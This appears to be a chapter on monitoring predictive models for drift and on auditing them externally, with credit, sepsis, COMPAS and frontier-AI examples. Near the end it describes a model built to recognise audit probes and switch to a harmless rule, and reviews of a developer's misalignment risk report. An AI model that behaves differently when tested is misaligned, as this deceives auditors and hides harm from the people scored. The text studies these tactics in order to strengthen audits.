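| **Alert volume** | Within a day | Alerts double on one ward |
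| **Overrides** | Within days | Doctors on night shifts dismiss almost every alert |
| **PPV** | When the outcomes of flagged cases are known | More of the alerts are false |
| **Sensitivity, AUROC and calibration** | When the outcomes of all cases are known | The model misses more cases, or its estimates are too low |

The first four checks can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become worse. Alerts may double in January because a flu outbreak has brought in twice as many patients with sepsis, in which case the model is working correctly. Doctors may override more alerts because more of them are false or because the ward is short of staff. The override rate may also fall because doctors have stopped checking the alerts, rather than because the alerts have improved.

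### What drifts

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in the relation between inputs and outcome.

Inputs drift, for example, when a bank launches a phone app and attracts younger applicants with short credit histories. The model's estimates for these applicants may still be right if it was trained on enough similar borrowers, but the bank has little reason to trust the estimates if there were only a few.

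An outcome's frequency can drift, such as when a virus sends more patients with sepsis to a hospital. If these patients look just like earlier patients with sepsis, the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and its positive predictive value rises. However, its risk estimates become too low, because a patient with a given set of test results is now more likely to have sepsis.

The relation between inputs and outcome drifts when, for example, interest rates rise and a bank's borrowers default more often than earlier borrowers with the same income and debts. The applications look no different, so the bank can't detect the change until borrowers miss payments.

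A recession can cause all of these changes at once. Separating them is still useful because a bank can sometimes correct for a change in frequency with one adjustment, while a changed relation may require a new model.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital. They used admissions from 2003 to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested the models on each of the next nine years. All seven came to overestimate the risk, but they still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees.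 The overestimate was closely linked to changes in how often patients had kidney injuries.

### The population stability index

Banks often summarise drift in a model's scores with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now (*a*, for actual) with the share when it developed the model (*e*, for expected):

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

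Suppose a lender uses three bands, and the share of applicants in the high-risk band falls from 30% to 20%.

| Risk band | Expected | Actual | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.0405 |
| **Medium** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **High** | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × −0.405 = 0.0405 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates a stable distribution and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. By that rule the distribution here is stable, even though the high-risk band has lost a third of its share. If the lender charges high-risk applicants a higher interest rate, its income could fall noticeably.

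The rule also ignores the number of applicants. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, PSI averages about 0.09 by chance alone, even if the lender compares them with a very large group of earlier applicants and nothing has changed. With 10,000 new applicants, that average falls to about 0.001. A PSI of 0.081 could therefore be chance variation at a small lender but clear evidence of a shift at a large one.

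A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't include outcomes. Suppose the shares stay at 20%, 50% and 30%, but default rates double in every band, from 2%, 6% and 20% to 4%, 12% and 40%. Defaults per 1,000 loans rise from 94 to 188, while the PSI is exactly 0. The index can't detect this change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The obvious solution is to wait for the outcomes, but they can mislead in several ways.

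One problem in monitoring a model is that some outcomes are known later than others. A bank that made a two-year loan six months ago may already know that the borrower has defaulted, but it can't yet know that the borrower will repay. If it calculates a default rate only from loans with a known outcome, nearly all of them will be defaults. It is better to compare loans at the same age, for example by comparing the share of January's borrowers who missed a payment within six months with the same share for July's borrowers. But early missed payments are only a substitute for default, because some borrowers who miss a payment recover, and others first get into trouble in the second year.

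Outcomes can also be missing altogether. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a welfare office that investigates only flagged claims doesn't learn about errors in the others.

The most reliable remedy is to approve a few flagged applicants at random. The earlier loan model had a threshold of 20% and a PPV of about 47%. That threshold implies that a default costs the bank four times as much as a good loan earns, say $4,000 and $1,000. If the bank lends to 100 randomly chosen flagged applicants, about 47 will default and 53 will repay, for a net loss of about $135,000. The bank can then estimate the model's PPV to within about ten percentage points.

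The test is much cheaper if the bank limits it to applicants just above the threshold. With an average default risk of 22%, the bank would lose $88,000 on defaults and earn $78,000 on the other loans, a net cost of $10,000. But it would learn nothing from these loans about applicants with much higher scores. Lending to people who are likely to default can also hurt them by leaving them with a debt and a worse credit record.

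Cheaper remedies rely on stronger assumptions. The bank can check with a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this leaves out anyone those lenders also refused. Or it can assume that refused applicants would have repaid like approved ones with similar records. This costs almost nothing, but the bank cannot test this assumption without lending to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

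### When the model changes the outcome

A model can appear less accurate when its predictions lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment. The model flags 60 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 60.

| | Without treatment | With treatment after alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, develop sepsis** | 60 | 30 |
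| **Not flagged, develop sepsis** | 40 | 40 |
| **All who develop sepsis** | 100 | 70 |
| **Measured sensitivity** | 60% | 43% |

The sensitivity measured from the hospital's records drops from 60% to 43%, although the model is as good as before. If treatment had prevented all 60 flagged cases, measured sensitivity would be zero. A model that had deteriorated, and whose alerts helped nobody, could also flag 30 of 70 cases, so the hospital can't tell from these figures alone whether the model is working or failing.

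Retraining the model on such records would be dangerous. They include many patients who showed the typical signs of approaching sepsis but never developed it, because doctors treated them in time. A new model would associate these signs with fairly low risk and give similar patients lower scores.

The hospital can avoid the problem by hiding alerts for a random group of patients. Suppose it would have 1,000 sepsis cases a year without alerts, and it hides alerts for a tenth of patients. About 100 of the cases will be in that group, enough to measure sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. But alerts would have prevented 30 of those cases. Hiding alerts is hard to defend once a trial has shown that they work.

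Doctors could instead review the records of flagged patients and judge who would have become septic without treatment. This takes a lot of time, and two doctors may disagree. Statisticians can also adjust for the treatment each patient received, but only if the records contain the reasons some patients received it and others did not. A hospital that can do none of this can still monitor the inputs and scores, which treatment after an alert affects much less.

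### How quickly should an alarm go off?

Even with perfect outcome data, results vary from week to week. A control chart separates ordinary variation from a real change by marking limits around the expected result.

Suppose a model flags 200 patients a week and has a PPV of 15%, so the hospital expects 30 true alerts. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is the square root of 200 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 5. A chart with limits three standard deviations from the average raises an alarm if the weekly number of true alerts falls below 15 or rises above 45.

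If the PPV drops to 10%, the hospital will average 20 true alerts a week, still inside those limits. It may wait months for a week with fewer than 15. With narrower limits, the hospital would detect the decline sooner but get more false alarms about the PPV.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 20 or above 40 (two standard deviations)** | About 6 months | About 2 weeks |
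| **Below 15 or above 45 (three standard deviations)** | About 9 years | About 11 weeks |
| **Cumulative shortfall of 13 or more** | More than 10 years | About 3 weeks |

A hospital with forty charts that each give a false alarm every six months would get about three false alarms every two weeks, and its staff would soon stop investigating them.

The last row describes a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Each week the hospital subtracts the number of true alerts from 25, halfway between 30 and 20, and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the hospital resets it to zero. Weeks with 21, 19 and 22 true alerts add 4, 6 and 3, which brings the total to 13 and sets off the alarm, even though none of the three counts would have crossed the widest limits. The chart detects a drop to 10% quickly because the hospital designed it for a drop of that size. It would take much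 longer to detect a drop to 13%, because the expected count would then be 26 and the total would tend to fall back to zero.

If a team applies an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate to its accumulated data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 32% after fifty tests. A sequential test accounts for this repetition. One version multiplies a running ratio by 0.10 / 0.15 for each flagged patient who has sepsis and by 0.90 / 0.85 for each who does not. If the PPV is still 15%, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the team checks.

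If the PPV is 10% from the start, the ratio reaches 100 after about 420 flagged patients, or roughly two weeks. But if the model works well for a year first, the ratio becomes so small that the test would need more than another year to detect a decline. The CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, so it is better suited to a model that has been working and may fail at any time.

How sensitive a monitoring alarm should be depends on the harm of a late alarm compared with the effort of investigating a false one. A hospital might accept several false alarms a year when monitoring a sepsis model, but very few when monitoring a model that predicts missed appointments.

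### What to do about a decline

The first step after an alarm is to look for a simple cause. If a laboratory has changed its units, for example, someone should convert the values back, because adjusting the model to fit the faulty data would add a second error.

**Changing the threshold** is quick and needs little data. It works well if the model still ranks cases correctly but flags too many or too few. It doesn't correct the model's estimates, so a bank that also uses them to set interest rates will still charge the wrong amounts.

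A bank can **recalibrate** its model when the default rate changes. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 20%, while the characteristics of defaulters and of borrowers who repay stay the same. The odds of default have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the bank multiplies the odds in every estimate by 2.25. An estimate of 10% becomes 20%. If the bank refuses applicants with estimates of 20% or more, this has the same effect on its decisions as lowering the threshold to 10%, but it also corrects the probabilities. Recalibration leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged, as a new threshold does, so it won't help if the model can no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones.

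A model that ranks cases badly needs **retraining** on newer data, and perhaps with new inputs. The bank then faces the delay in loan outcomes again. If a recession began six months ago, no borrower has yet gone through two years of it, so a model trained on completed loans will mostly reflect the years before.

Staff should stop using a model if it does more harm than good and cannot be repaired quickly. They need another way to make the decision, such as an older model or manual review, and someone needs the authority to switch. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

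Owners can combine these responses. A bank might raise its estimates by a fixed amount while it builds a new model. The Federal Reserve lists such temporary corrections, which bankers call overlays, alongside adjustment and redevelopment. The Australian Government's standard for public agencies, *Validate, assess, and update model*, also includes changes to the steps that prepare a model's inputs or process its outputs.

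### When a change needs a new review

Repairing a model changes it, so the evidence for the old version may no longer apply. Recalibration changes every estimate but not the order of cases, so a check on recent data may be enough. Retraining can change any part of the model, so the retrained model needs a new validation before staff rely on it.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a developer who wants to retrain a model twice a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review the intended changes in advance, together with the device.

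The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact. The manufacturer of a sepsis model might propose retraining it every six months on new records with the same inputs. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and PPV, overall and for older patients. It would also assess risks, such as an improvement for most patients that hides worse performance for people with cancer.

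If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release each new version that meets the plan's terms without another submission. A change outside the plan, such as using an adult sepsis model on children, would still need one. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The approach is based on a 2022 law, which allows the FDA to require manufacturers to notify it or others if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance also covers models that update themselves automatically. In the 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the guidance, a competitor must compare its device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under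 a plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA had never examined could become the standard for new products.

Change control plans save time, but they rely on the manufacturer to test its own updates honestly. A plan that requires "acceptable performance" gives the manufacturer far more freedom than one with a numerical limit and a fixed test set. The plans cover changes to the model, but drift can make a model perform worse even if nobody changes it.

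The FDA has made less progress on monitoring for drift. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after launch, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had still not published the final version in October 2026, when it made the guidance a priority for the next twelve months. The FDA has also asked the public which measures, data sources and methods would suit monitoring in real use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI had been looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for such monitoring.

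### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give some idea of how often devices fail after launch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers began 79 recalls (43%) within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

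Such early recalls suggest that many devices were faulty from the beginning, since drift usually takes longer to cause problems. Better validation might have prevented some of these recalls. Recalls often took a long time to resolve. At the end of the study, 108 were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected, which is a good reason to monitor how staff use a device as well as its performance scores.

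The two studies differ on how much clinical evidence matters. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Similarly, in the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated risk of a recall within a year, for a typical device with no reported safety problems, was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. For devices whose documents did not make clear whether a study existed, the recall rate was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference.

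Hardware may be part of the explanation, since a scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to its predictions. Ren and colleagues accounted for whether the AI was part of a physical device, and found that 12.1% of such devices were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

Recalls are a poor measure of drift because they include mechanical faults and leave out models that deteriorate without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues also had to exclude software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that repaired a failing model through such an update would not appear in their figures.

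### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of the systems it classifies as high-risk, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the act's requirements (European Union, 2024). The provider is usually the developer, which may have to get the data from the banks or hospitals that use its product. The act defines the purpose of this monitoring as finding out whether the system needs immediate correction or preventive action.

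The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules in the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which applies from the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But no system is legally high-risk until the other rules apply, so in practice the duty begins on the later dates.

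Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan. The European Commission had planned to impose a binding template, but will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their product, but may make plans harder to compare.

High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date fall under the act only after a significant change in their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender with an old credit model could therefore avoid complying for years by leaving the design alone, which gives it a reason to put off changes that a drifting model may need.

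## What makes an audit external, and what must the auditor see?

The owners of predictive models do most of the monitoring themselves and usually decide which results to publish. A borrower or patient who doubts those results needs someone else to check them. An external audit can provide that check if the auditor is independent of the owner, has criteria to apply, and can see enough to apply them.

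### Conditions from older fields

Aerospace companies have used audits since the 1960s to find faults in how the parts of an aircraft work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, draw three conditions for an audit from this practice. The auditor must be external and independent, the process must follow a standard or certification scheme, and the evidence must come from the level at which the fault can occur. If a fault can arise between two components, the auditor needs results from testing them together.

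The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why auditors need evidence about more than the software itself. According to Davis and colleagues, Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the gap in training. Similarly, an auditor who recalculates a sepsis model's AUROC from stored records won't notice that nurses on one ward have muted the alerts.

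An auditor needs a standard specific enough to test. "Our loan model is fair to women" could mean many things, but an auditor can test whether, among borrowers who repaid, the bank flagged women at most three percentage points more often than men at the threshold in use. Someone also has to set the criterion before seeing the results, because the choice of measure can decide which group appears to be treated worse, as Amsterdam's results showed.

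In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and method where there is no agreed standard. It also suggests questions for any audit, including whether the system suits the setting where people use it, whether the data are good enough, and whether someone outside development has the power to intervene.

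Davis and colleagues examined how far published work on AI audits meets the three conditions. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that covered how the parts of a system work together, not just the model. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5% of the 58, followed by hiring at 12.1%.

Most of the documents did not meet the criterion of independence, as nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did often omitted the auditor's position or qualifications. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents aimed to assess 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust.

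Davis and colleagues selected all 58 for meeting the condition on system-level evidence, but some fell short in practice. For example, one study claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma but measured only the model's performance, such as its sensitivity.

These figures describe the literature better than they describe professional practice. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. The November 2024 searches mainly covered academic databases, where confidential audits for banks or hospitals would not appear.

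### Audits with and without the owner's consent

An owner that commissions an audit can give the auditor records that no outsider could otherwise obtain, but it can also limit the audit's scope. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, by outside researchers who worked with the company to gain access. The researchers examined only one product because they could not get enough access to cover the others.

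Even when a law requires an audit, the owner may choose and pay the auditor, as with New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Verma and colleagues explain that these bodies examine the technical documents and risk management, and often test the system.

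Researchers and journalists can also audit a model without its owner's consent. A well-known example is *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the US non-profit newsroom ProPublica. They studied COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, then used criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years.

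They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffended, medium or high score** | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Did not reoffend, medium or high score** | 805 | 349 |
| **Reoffended, low score** | 532 | 461 |
| **Did not reoffend, low score** | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
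| **PPV** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, as the similar PPVs show, and that ProPublica had ignored the difference in overall reoffending rates. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

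ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly. Because reoffending rates differed between groups, COMPAS, like Smart Check, could not score equally across groups on every measure, and nobody had decided beforehand which measure it had to satisfy. ProPublica's measure seems more relevant to a defendant who would not have reoffended, and Northpointe's to a judge deciding how much weight to give a score. Neither measure can correct for bias in the outcome data, since police may be more likely to arrest some offenders than others.

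In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein showed that the journalists had mistakenly kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, while excluding those who had not. This raised the reoffending rate in the data from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error lowers the PPV but barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Barenstein could check this because ProPublica had published its data, which rarely happens when a model's owner commissions the audit.

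Auditors who work without consent take risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models can lose their access or face legal threats. This has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for research done in good faith.

### What each kind of access can support

An auditor's conclusions can't go further than the evidence the auditor has seen. For the loan model, the possibilities look like this.

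| The auditor has | A claim the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only** | Changing an applicant's age alone does not change the score | How often the model is wrong about real applicants |
| **Documents** | A reviewer approved the model before launch | Whether the model works as the documents describe |
| **Data and outcomes** | Among borrowers who repaid, the bank flagged 5% of men and 8% of women | How the model would treat applicants unlike those in the data |
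| **Model internals** | The model does not use postcode as an input | Whether its estimates match what happens |
| **Results of tests the owner runs** | Potentially, anything the owner's data and model can show | Whether the owner ran the agreed test on complete records |

An auditor who sees **outputs only** can test pairs of invented applications, as a validator does with a vendor's model. If changing only the age changes the score, the model uses age. If the score stays the same, the model may still disadvantage young people through a related input, such as years in the current job. The auditor needs realistic applications to check for this, and also needs to know who repaid in order to count errors.

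**Documents** are the right evidence for claims about the owner's conduct. An external auditor can use them to repeat the internal auditors' checks, such as whether validation came before launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates policies and organisation charts from operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records. The distinction is useful for external audits too, because a policy may require loan officers to review every flag, but only interviews or logs can show whether they do.

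**Data and outcomes** let the auditor recalculate error rates, calibration and PPV for each group. They can also show that a model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) used the scores, insurance claims and medical records of almost 50,000 patients to study a model that a US hospital used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

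The gap arose because the model predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The cost predictions were fairly accurate for both groups, so an auditor who had only the scores and the costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

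**Model internals** include the code, the inputs and the fitted weights. An auditor can use them to search for odd behaviour that no record in the data would trigger, and to confirm that the bank has installed the version it submitted for audit. This may take an afternoon for a short regression equation, but the weights of a large neural network are hard to interpret, so the auditor still has to run tests. Even knowing exactly how the model calculates its predictions doesn't show whether borrowers default as often as it predicts.

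If privacy law or trade secrets prevent the owner from sharing its records, it can **run tests on the auditor's behalf**, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined Smart Check. The auditor writes the code, and the owner runs it and returns the totals. The developer of the health model similarly repeated the analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. That result is easy to believe because it was against the developer's interests. A developer that reported no bias would need more evidence. The auditor could watch the test run, compare the number of records with the owner's accounts, and trace 100 randomly chosen records back to the original files.

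Owners often cite intellectual property as a reason to limit access. Davis and colleagues answer that other industries have trade secrets too, yet regulators in an international audit programme for medical devices have full access to what they audit. Relying on vendors can also limit access. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A bank that expects an audit should write the auditor's access into its contract with the vendor.

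### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose a bank's model has a false positive rate of 5% for men and 8% for women. To detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an auditor needs about this many people without the condition in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. For 5% and 8%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 people per group, and detecting a smaller difference requires far more people.

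| False positive rates to tell apart | People without the condition, per group |
|---|---|
| **5% and 15%** | About 140 |
| **5% and 10%** | About 430 |
| **5% and 8%** | About 1,055 |
| **5% and 6%** | About 8,150 |

The false positive rate is calculated only from people without the condition, which here means borrowers who repaid. If 10% of borrowers default, an auditor comparing this rate between women and men needs about 1,170 loans to each group. Comparing false negative rates of 5% and 8% would take 1,055 defaulters in each group, and therefore about 10,550 loans per group. If one group makes up only 5% of borrowers, a simple random sample large enough to compare the false positive rates would contain more than 23,000 loans. Drawing a separate sample from each group would require fewer loans.

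An audit that uses too few cases tends to favour the model's owner. With 200 repaying borrowers in each group, the auditor might find 10 false positives among the men and 16 among the women, a difference of three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about two points in the women's favour to eight points against them. An audit of this size would miss a true difference of three points about three times in four. The auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", and many readers would take that to mean the model treats both groups equally. The auditor should therefore state in advance how large a difference would count as a failure, and include the confidence interval in the report.

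The auditor should also draw the sample from the full log of decisions. Even a sample of 10,000 loans is poor evidence if the bank left out the branches that generate the most complaints.

### Payment, gaming and liability

An auditor who depends on the owner for income has a reason to be lenient. Owners may also look for auditors known to be easy to satisfy.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements.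 Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed all of these things together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Predictive models are also harder to measure than smoke, which gives a lenient auditor more room to choose a flattering test. But the incentives aren't specific to pollution, and a regulator could assign auditors to lenders in the same way.

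An auditor can depend on a model's owner for access as well as money. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as the freedom to judge methods and findings and to publish without undue influence. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests over time. In a 2025 exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers designed new tests for AI agents, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. An auditor who loses access when the owner is displeased has a similar weakness, even if someone else pays the fee.

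An owner can also deceive an honest auditor by making the model behave well only during the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, demonstrated a similar deception with predictive models. LIME and SHAP estimate which inputs matter to a model by feeding it many slightly altered records. The researchers built a model that classified real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered record. The tools often failed to identify race as the deciding input.

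An auditor can use a simple check to confirm that the submitted model is the one in use: rescore real cases and compare the results with the owner's logs. If the auditor rescores 500 past loan applications and gets different scores from those the bank recorded at the time, the bank has submitted a different model or changed the inputs. Keeping the test cases secret helps too, because a developer who knows them can tune the model to pass without improving it on other cases. The auditor also has to test at the threshold used in practice, because a face-search system that passes at 0.90 might not pass at the 0.80 that police may use.

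Legal liability could make auditors more careful, but it may also make their reports narrower. The NTIA reports one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. An auditor could then safely certify that a difference in error rates is below three percentage points, but would probably refuse to certify that a model is fair. That may be an improvement, since the evidence can support only the narrower claim, but owners may still advertise the result as proof that the model is fair.

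### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

Someone also has to check the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The requirements include what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

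The general standard contains most of the rules on independence. A certifier that has advised a client on its management system may not certify that system for two years, and the people who carried out an audit may not decide on the certificate. Certificates last three years, with a check at least once a year. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. The client still pays the certifier, which the standard describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

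A certificate under this scheme covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks whether a bank assigns responsibility for its models, assesses their risks and corrects problems it finds. The auditor doesn't have to establish that the loan model's false positive rate is equal for men and women, so a certified bank can still have a poor model. The standard supplies two of the conditions from aerospace, independence and a fixed procedure, but a borrower who wants to know about the model's errors also needs an audit of the model and its use.

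### Auditing developers of general-purpose AI

A loan model has one task, which is to predict an outcome that eventually becomes known. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, has many uses, and its developers worry most about catastrophes that may never have occurred. An auditor can't calculate an error rate for such events, so the audit has to examine the company's reasoning and conduct as well as the model.

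In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of this kind for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, which they would use to check the companies' claims about safety and security and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would include models that a company uses only internally. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

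The proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system. At the next level, they get more access and review the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. The proposal also aims to protect auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the market it would create, though the proposed rules would also bind them.

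METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

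The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not check the evidence itself.

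Auditors can still identify a weak argument by examining it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's conclusion in the February 2026 report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and was not adequately supported.

METR has since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. They could publish their main conclusions about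 risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust their judgement of the redacted evidence.

With the extra access, METR endorsed only part of the company's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

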